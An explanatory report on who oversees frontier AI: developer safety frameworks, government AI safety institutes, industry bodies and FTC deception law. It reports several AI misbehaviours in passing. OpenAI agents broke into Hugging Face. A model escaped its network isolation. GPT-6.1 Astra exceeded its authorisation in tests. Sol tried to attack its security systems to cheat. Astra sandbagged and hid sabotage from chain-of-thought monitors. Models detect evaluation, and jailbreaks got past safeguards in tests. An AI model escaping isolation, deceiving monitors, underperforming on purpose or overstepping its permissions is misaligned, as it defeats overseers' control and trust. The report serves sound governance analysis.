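# Self-governance by frontier AI developers and government AI safety institutes: who does what in frontier AI oversight

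## Who oversees frontier AI, and what work is there to divide?

Frontier AI oversight means assessing how dangerous the most capable AI models are and acting on the results. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, also do much of the oversight. They set their own danger thresholds, test their own models and decide when to release them. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, that test the same models. Most do so by agreement with the companies and have no power to forbid anything.

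The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 used "frontier" for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a Digital Watch survey from about the end of 2024. *Frontier Model Forum*, a joint announcement by four companies that Google posted in July 2023, applied the term more narrowly, to models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read strictly, the companies' definition excludes every model already on the market. Under either definition, a model stops counting as frontier as better ones appear, so any rule for frontier models needs regular updating.

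### Why the developer knows most

A developer chooses the training data, observes the model throughout training, holds its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and often uses it internally before anyone outside the company has seen it. It also keeps records of what the model does in use. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts to learn how outsiders might notice an AI system operating beyond human control. They identified a dozen kinds of trace, from conversations that users post online to unexpected network traffic. Outsiders can collect some of these without any company's help, but many of the most informative traces, such as internal logs and model telemetry (the automatic record of a running system), belong to the companies. Bollinger and colleagues concluded that open sources alone cannot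 reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

Even if a developer hands over its records, outside reviewers might not be able to assess its model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The maker of COMPAS keeps its method secret, but the method is simple enough that a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the maker disclosed it. Recent frontier models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. It also affects the developer's own tests. The developer has more information about the model than anyone else but does not fully understand it.

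Rost draws broader patterns from six cases that he rated alone. He offers them as hypotheses and concedes that his sample cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions. The underlying premise that an overseer must be able to independently evaluate what it oversees is harder to dispute.

### The bodies involved

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities, the thresholds for them, and what the company will do if a model reaches those thresholds. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices and information.

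A safety institute is a government-funded technical body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency, and makes voluntary agreements with developers.

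Regulators, unlike institutes, have legal powers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Digital Watch found that it was the only early institute with regulatory authority.

External auditors and external evaluators work outside both the companies and the state. Auditors check whether a company keeps to its controls and promises, while evaluators test the model itself. Auditors gained a larger role, at least on paper, in the autumn of 2026, when leading American companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

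### Six jobs

Suppose that a company has trained a model with an unusual talent for finding flaws in software, a talent that would serve a criminal as well as a security team. Overseeing that model involves six jobs:

1. Setting danger thresholds. Someone has to say how much skill is too much: whether the line lies, for instance, at speeding up an expert's work or at breaking into a defended network unaided.
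2. Testing models. Evaluators measure what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold.
3. Checking safeguards and promises. If the company has promised to block certain requests and to guard the weights against theft, someone has to find out whether it does.
4. Deciding on release. The model may go to everyone, to a few selected customers or to nobody.
5. Investigating incidents. After a break-in that involves the model, someone has to establish what happened and why.
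6. Imposing penalties. A company that has broken a rule may face a fine, an order or a ban.

In most places the company would set the threshold, run most of the tests and decide on the release. An institute might test the model too, if the company gave it access. Only a body with legal powers could impose a penalty.

### Verifying and enforcing

Verifying means using one's own evidence to establish that a claim about a model or a company's conduct is true. Enforcing means imposing a consequence on a company that does not comply.

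A 2024 test illustrates the difference. The British and American institutes jointly tested the safeguards of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, by trying jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give answers its developer has tried to block. According to Digital Watch, the model gave "answers that should have been prevented". The institutes could tell Anthropic and the public that the safeguards could fail, but they had no power to fine the company, order a repair or hold the model back.

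A public body can also have the opposite weakness, the power to fine companies without the ability to test their models. It then has to rely on the companies' own measurements and may never learn that it has grounds for a fine. At the end of 2024, Digital Watch doubted whether the AI Office's safety unit would have the staff and money to test models as the British and American institutes did.

Rost takes a fuller account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. It requires that others can observe the conduct in question, that a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that the same body can impose consequences. Verification allows others to observe the conduct, and enforcement imposes the consequences. Voluntary arrangements easily leave out the duty to justify the conduct. For example, a company may hand over a model for testing without having to answer to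 anyone about the results.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets all these conditions for medical devices that use AI. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, holds public advisory meetings, and can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 such devices, about three quarters of them in radiology. Most are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess, and none is generative (able to produce text or images, as frontier models do). The FDA's record shows that one agency can both verify and enforce, but not whether it could do so for a frontier model.

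### From pledges to institutes

The present arrangement began on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments carried no penalty. According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), the companies agreed to carry out internal and external security testing before release, and to share information across the industry and with governments and civil society. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, called the commitments a critical step toward responsible AI.

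External testing needs skilled outsiders, and governments had few. Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, said in 2024 that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance". At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the participating countries agreed that they needed a technical and measurable understanding of AI risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two institutes that month. Britain backed its institute with £100 million through 2030, while the American institute had a budget of $10 million. Both were to study the most capable models and leave most everyday uses of AI to others. Ilott argued that a single body for every AI risk would duplicate government. Critics replied that this focus neglected harms from systems already in use, namely bias, loss of privacy and economic disruption.

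At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies thus kept two of the six jobs, setting thresholds and deciding on release, but publicly committed to a way of doing them.

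In 2025 both founding governments took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*).

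The American change, often described as the same turn, removed "safety" from the institute's name without adding "security". In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Yet the centre's assigned risks (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) overlapped heavily with Kyle's list. The larger departure was its further task of guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

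The centre has since changed its name again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its page. NIST gives no reason there, but the likely one is President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

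In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved the British institute, which kept its name, from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. In October the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same week, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grew louder.

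### Institutes elsewhere, and their network

Other governments followed Britain and the United States within about a year, but set up rather different bodies. The starting dates and early budgets below come from Digital Watch.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Start | Home | Early funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, with a safety unit | January 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million |
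| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | No figure given |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, an existing body | $50 million, from October 2022 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal industry and science ministry | C$50 million |

South Korea presented its institute at the Seoul summit. France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and Australia and Kenya announced their own initiatives.

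These ten jurisdictions, counting Britain and the United States, are the members of an international network that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China and India are not members. Digital Watch dates the network's founding to the Seoul summit of May 2024, while the British government dates it to November 2024, when the network first met, in San Francisco. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

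The new name fits what the members do together. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their first joint guidance, which they presented at their meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is mainly for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose a test that fits the question, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep usable logs. Members also published papers on unsettled points. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they can about their methods but withhold details that would help an attacker. INESIA advised evaluators with little time or access to start from the decision the test is meant to inform.

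All of this concerns testing, one of the six jobs. Common methods could let one institute rely on another's results, but they give no member power over a company. The members also still have national aims. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions.

### Two positions

The case for leaving most of the work to developers is that their staff know how a model was built and what it does well, and can change a test or a safeguard within days, while a law may take years. The Frontier Model Forum's founders said it would use their technical and operational expertise to benefit everyone else, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI called the Forum "well-positioned to act quickly". Few company spokespeople have claimed that self-governance is enough. Makanju said in the same statement that advanced AI requires oversight and governance,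 and one of the Forum's stated aims was to enable independent evaluations.

Governments base their claim to oversee frontier AI on their public mandate. If a model helps someone attack a hospital or make a weapon, the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk and have no say in the company's decisions. An elected government is accountable to those people, and its testers don't profit from releasing a model early. The AI Security Institute says on its website that governments have a critical role in making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

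Governments have no commercial stake in any single AI product, but they do have some stake in the industry. When Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. NIST lists US dominance of international standards among the purposes of its AI centre. A government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign competitors has some reason to prefer favourable findings about their models, though a weaker one than the companies have.

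Oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the people who hold the mandate can get the knowledge, and on what terms. An institute that tests by agreement with a company learns only what the company allows. Japan has tried to bring the knowledge in through staffing. Many members of its institute, including some of its leaders, work there part time and keep their jobs in industry. Akiko Murakami, its executive director, describes this as a way to keep the institute close to current practice. It also means that some of the people who judge the technology are paid by the industry that builds or sells it.

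## What do developers promise, and who checks that they keep their word?

Frontier developers make their main promises in safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required these documents at the time. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, and OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still treats the voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

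### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that document, shows the usual steps by which a company applies a framework to a model.

The company first names the capabilities it will track. OpenAI tracks a capability if the company can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently qualify. OpenAI also used to track persuasion, but dropped it from the second version of its framework because its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm.

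OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of creating one without human intervention.

The third step is evaluation. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. If a result needs confirmation, OpenAI can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI then makes a "holistic" judgement based on all the evidence, not the scores alone.

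If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards such as refusals, monitoring of users and protection of the model's weights. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The company publishes its test results and its reasons for release, but may summarise or withhold parts to protect safety or intellectual property.

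The weakest step is often the evaluation. Anthropic found that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. In these cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. From October 2024 its policy had required the company to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from a threshold.

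### Who decides, and who can change the text

The three frameworks leave the decision inside the company, though with different internal checks. The Google DeepMind column describes the version of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
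| Further check | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and must approve some decisions | A board committee oversees decisions | Google's own corporate oversight |
| Changes to the text | The two officers propose, and the board approves after consulting the Trust | OpenAI issues a new version with a change log | Google DeepMind issues a new version |

A developer's board can overrule its executives, as in any company. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. In other cases, the two officers decide and then inform the board and the Trust.

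Anthropic's policy also gives outsiders a limited role. About once a year, a third party is to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The policy requires outside experts to review a risk report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can request a review at other times and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers may publish their criticism, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

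A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it can automate AI research to a specified degree. A model can meet that threshold if AI progress runs at twice its previous pace, plausibly because of automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet this test if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic decides when the mandatory outside review begins and can also redefine the condition for it.

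Frequent revision has practical advantages. Anthropic's change log shows that it dropped some test methods because they were outdated, and later gave the Trust more power. But revision can also narrow a promise just as it takes effect. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic amended the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed. It published the amendment and its reasoning, so outsiders could at least object.

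OpenAI's written procedure also depends on the people who carry it out. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Outsiders cannot check who still does the work as directly as they can compare two versions of a framework.

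### Anthropic's pause pledge

The clearest change in any of these promises came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

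Version 3.0 dropped it. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the most demanding measures are in the second group, including security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. The change weakened commitments about future models, but GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

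Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, the ambiguous thresholds made it hard to persuade others that a danger was real. Second, governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and federal safety rules in the United States had made little progress. Third, no company could implement on its own some of the safeguards that future models might need. A report by the research organisation RAND had found the highest of its security standards "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards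 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Some conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. An April 2026 revision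 made explicit that the company may also pause in other circumstances, though it does not have to.

In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It calls the roadmap goals public targets that it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments". These documents give outsiders more to examine, but they are a weaker restraint than the pledge because an unfavourable report does not by itself stop a release.

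People still disagree about whether the old pledge ever bound Anthropic. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The insider conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A critic replied to the post on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments.

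Both accounts can be correct, since the written policy allowed revision while staff described it as a firm limit. The power to revise matters more to an outsider deciding how much to trust such a document, because a company is most likely to use it when its promise has become hard to keep. Anthropic implies as much when it argues that competition makes pausing harder, and its new promises to delay are weakest when a competitor is close behind.

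### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 shows a framework in use at its highest level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary at that point.

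OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls. It also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. The pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

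On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers.

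| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Finding that Astra might be Critical | OpenAI alone |
| 7 August | Stricter controls and a partial pause | OpenAI alone |
| Before release | Testing of the model and its safeguards | OpenAI, with outside testers including UK AISI |
| 28 August | Restart of a large training run | OpenAI alone |
| 1 September | Designation of Astra as Critical | OpenAI alone |
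| 1 September | Finding that the safeguards were sufficient | OpenAI alone |
| 3 September | Start of a staged release | OpenAI alone |

The evidence for the Critical designation was substantial. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. It also scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI could have presented these results less plainly if it had wanted to avoid the Critical label.

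The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. The remaining requests still had to get past other filters and monitors. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra did better than Sol on both measures, but OpenAI itself sets and applies the standard for deciding whether the risk of severe harm has been reduced enough.

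OpenAI relies partly on monitoring Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that the model produces as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide acts of sabotage. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves OpenAI depending more on its measurements of Astra's good behaviour when one way of checking those measurements has become less reliable.

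OpenAI's compliance with its own framework is also debatable. The 2025 text required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework contained no such standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, pointed out this gap when the text appeared. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

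In August OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met its new controls instead of stopping all of it. It could argue that Astra was not yet officially Critical, or that the new controls amounted to the missing standard. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but its announcements of 1 and 3 September used the old threshold and mentioned no new version. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out what a Critical model required while it was preparing to release one. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether that satisfied the promise.

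In the last step, publication, OpenAI went further than the framework required. It issued a long system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, and amended it on 22 September to add results from updated alignment tests (OpenAI, 2026). Readers who want to know what the company knew on the day of release have to separate the original text from the later additions.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

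Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI gave up a product launch while competing hard with Anthropic and Google, though no regulator had ordered it to, and this is the best evidence so far that self-restraint can bind a company. In a separate case that month, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model in training used a configuration flaw to get around its network isolation and reach the internet on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, described the halt based on the company's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. In that account, OpenAI also described a new requirement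 for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage, and acknowledged that they would slow releases.

But the case for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was partly commercial. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the summer's incidents had already hurt OpenAI's reputation. A model that behaves well for ordinary customers but greatly helps a few attackers would be a harder test of the company's restraint, because selling it would remain profitable. The decision shows that OpenAI acted on bad results from its own tests, but it provides little evidence about dangers those tests miss.

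### The Frontier Model Forum

Each company fears losing ground if it acts alone, so companies could use an industry body to agree on common rules. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, alongside its four founders. The Forum depends on support from the companies whose practices it discusses.

The Frontier Model Forum works mostly by sharing knowledge. It lists workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security and on frontier frameworks, and publishes issue briefs and technical reports. It also runs an AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from member companies and philanthropists and pays for outside research. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. A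 company that discovers a new jailbreak can then warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

None of this amounts to enforcement. The founding announcement set conditions for membership, including a demonstrated commitment to safety, but named no penalty for a member that later fell short. An association can usually expel a member. An expelled company would lose some standing and access to some information, but expulsion would not prevent it from releasing a model.

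American antitrust law also limits what the members can agree on, because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Sharing a security flaw usually raises little difficulty, because it helps customers and leaves each company free to act. An agreement to delay new models, or to cap their abilities, looks much more like an agreement to restrict supply. If members jointly punished a company that refused to join in, they could also be accused of organising a boycott. Companies can defend some joint safety standards by showing that they benefit customers more than they harm competition, but they face legal risk until they do.

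On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds that no leading developer would cross without first demonstrating adequate safeguards. The Forum has not produced an agreement of this kind. The aim was to keep careful companies from suffering commercially for their caution. The first requirement would be that the developer can monitor the system well enough. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported the proposal in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The proposal resembles the industry-wide half of Anthropic's new policy, though Anthropic went further and wrote that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are good enough. Both companies have concluded that promises made separately are too weak, but neither can make its proposal a rule for other developers.

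### Scoring companies against their promises

Outsiders can at least compare what companies promised with what they have disclosed. The fullest comparison covers the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023 onward. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that had signed by then against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. It gives credit only for conduct that a company had made public.

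The average score was little more than half of the possible total. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have kept their promise with good security that they did not describe, and secrecy about defences can be sensible. But the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept this promise.

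Companies have records that are unavailable to such a study, and Anthropic has used its own to report lapses. Reviewing the first year of its policy in October 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make a model look safer than it was. In one area, the tests had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses all posed minimal risk. It then doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin, which it said nobody could yet measure with confidence.

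Anthropic was unusually candid about breaching its own rules, and a company that hid such breaches would have looked better. The episode also shows the limits of self-assessment, because Anthropic itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rules it had failed to meet. Each change may have been sensible, but an independent reviewer might have asked for better tests before agreeing to looser requirements.

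Rost considers frontier companies' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six he compared, but he included them because they are the rules that operate in practice for the most capable systems. Outsiders have since gained somewhat more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations had begun to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

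### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against companies for "deceptive" practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

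The FTC has long applied this rule to privacy policies. No general federal law requires a company to promise to keep its customers' data private, but a company that breaks such a promise may have deceived them. For a first offence, the agency usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek large fines if the company violates it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of an earlier privacy order.

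Safety frameworks only partly fit this model. Specific statements of fact are the best candidates for a deception case. If a company claimed that an outside group had tested a model when none had, or that it monitored all uses of a model when it monitored only some, the FTC could compare the claim with the company's records. A promise to release a model only when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is much harder to enforce, because the company can answer that it honestly believed they did. Words such as "aim" and "expect" further protect companies, as Anthropic's warning that its roadmap goals are not commitments protects Anthropic.

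Openly changing a promise is legally safer for a company than quietly breaking it. Anthropic published its new policy when it dropped the pause pledge, so customers who signed up afterwards could hardly claim that the old text had misled them. Earlier customers might have a better argument, but someone would have to show that the pledge had influenced their purchase. The law protects people as consumers, but many of the people a catastrophic failure would hurt have never bought anything from the company.

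On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, a power that outside researchers and most safety institutes lack, so an investigation could show whether public statements matched internal records. Such investigations are normally confidential, and confirming one does not mean the agency has found a violation.

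## What can a government institute find out by testing a model?

A safety institute learns about a model mainly by running it. UK AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and publishes many of its results. Its tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that a model cannot.

### How an evaluation works

Before an institute evaluates an unreleased model, it makes an agreement with the developer. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In December 2025, UK AISI also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on capability and safeguard tests. In return, developers can ask testers to take security precautions. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, for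 example, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier evaluations.

What an institute can learn depends on the kind of access it has. Through the public interface, testers can check how well the safeguards hold up against an ordinary user, but when the model refuses a request, they cannot tell whether it could have done the task. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses. They may also ask the developer to switch off its classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. If testers can also read the model's reasoning, they may learn why it acted as it did.

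In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers much more access than the public interface allows. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says this included unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could keep attacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, plus live classifier scores that helped testers refine each attack. Neither company lists model weights or training data among the materials it shared.

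An institute can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download the weights. UK AISI has tested several, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

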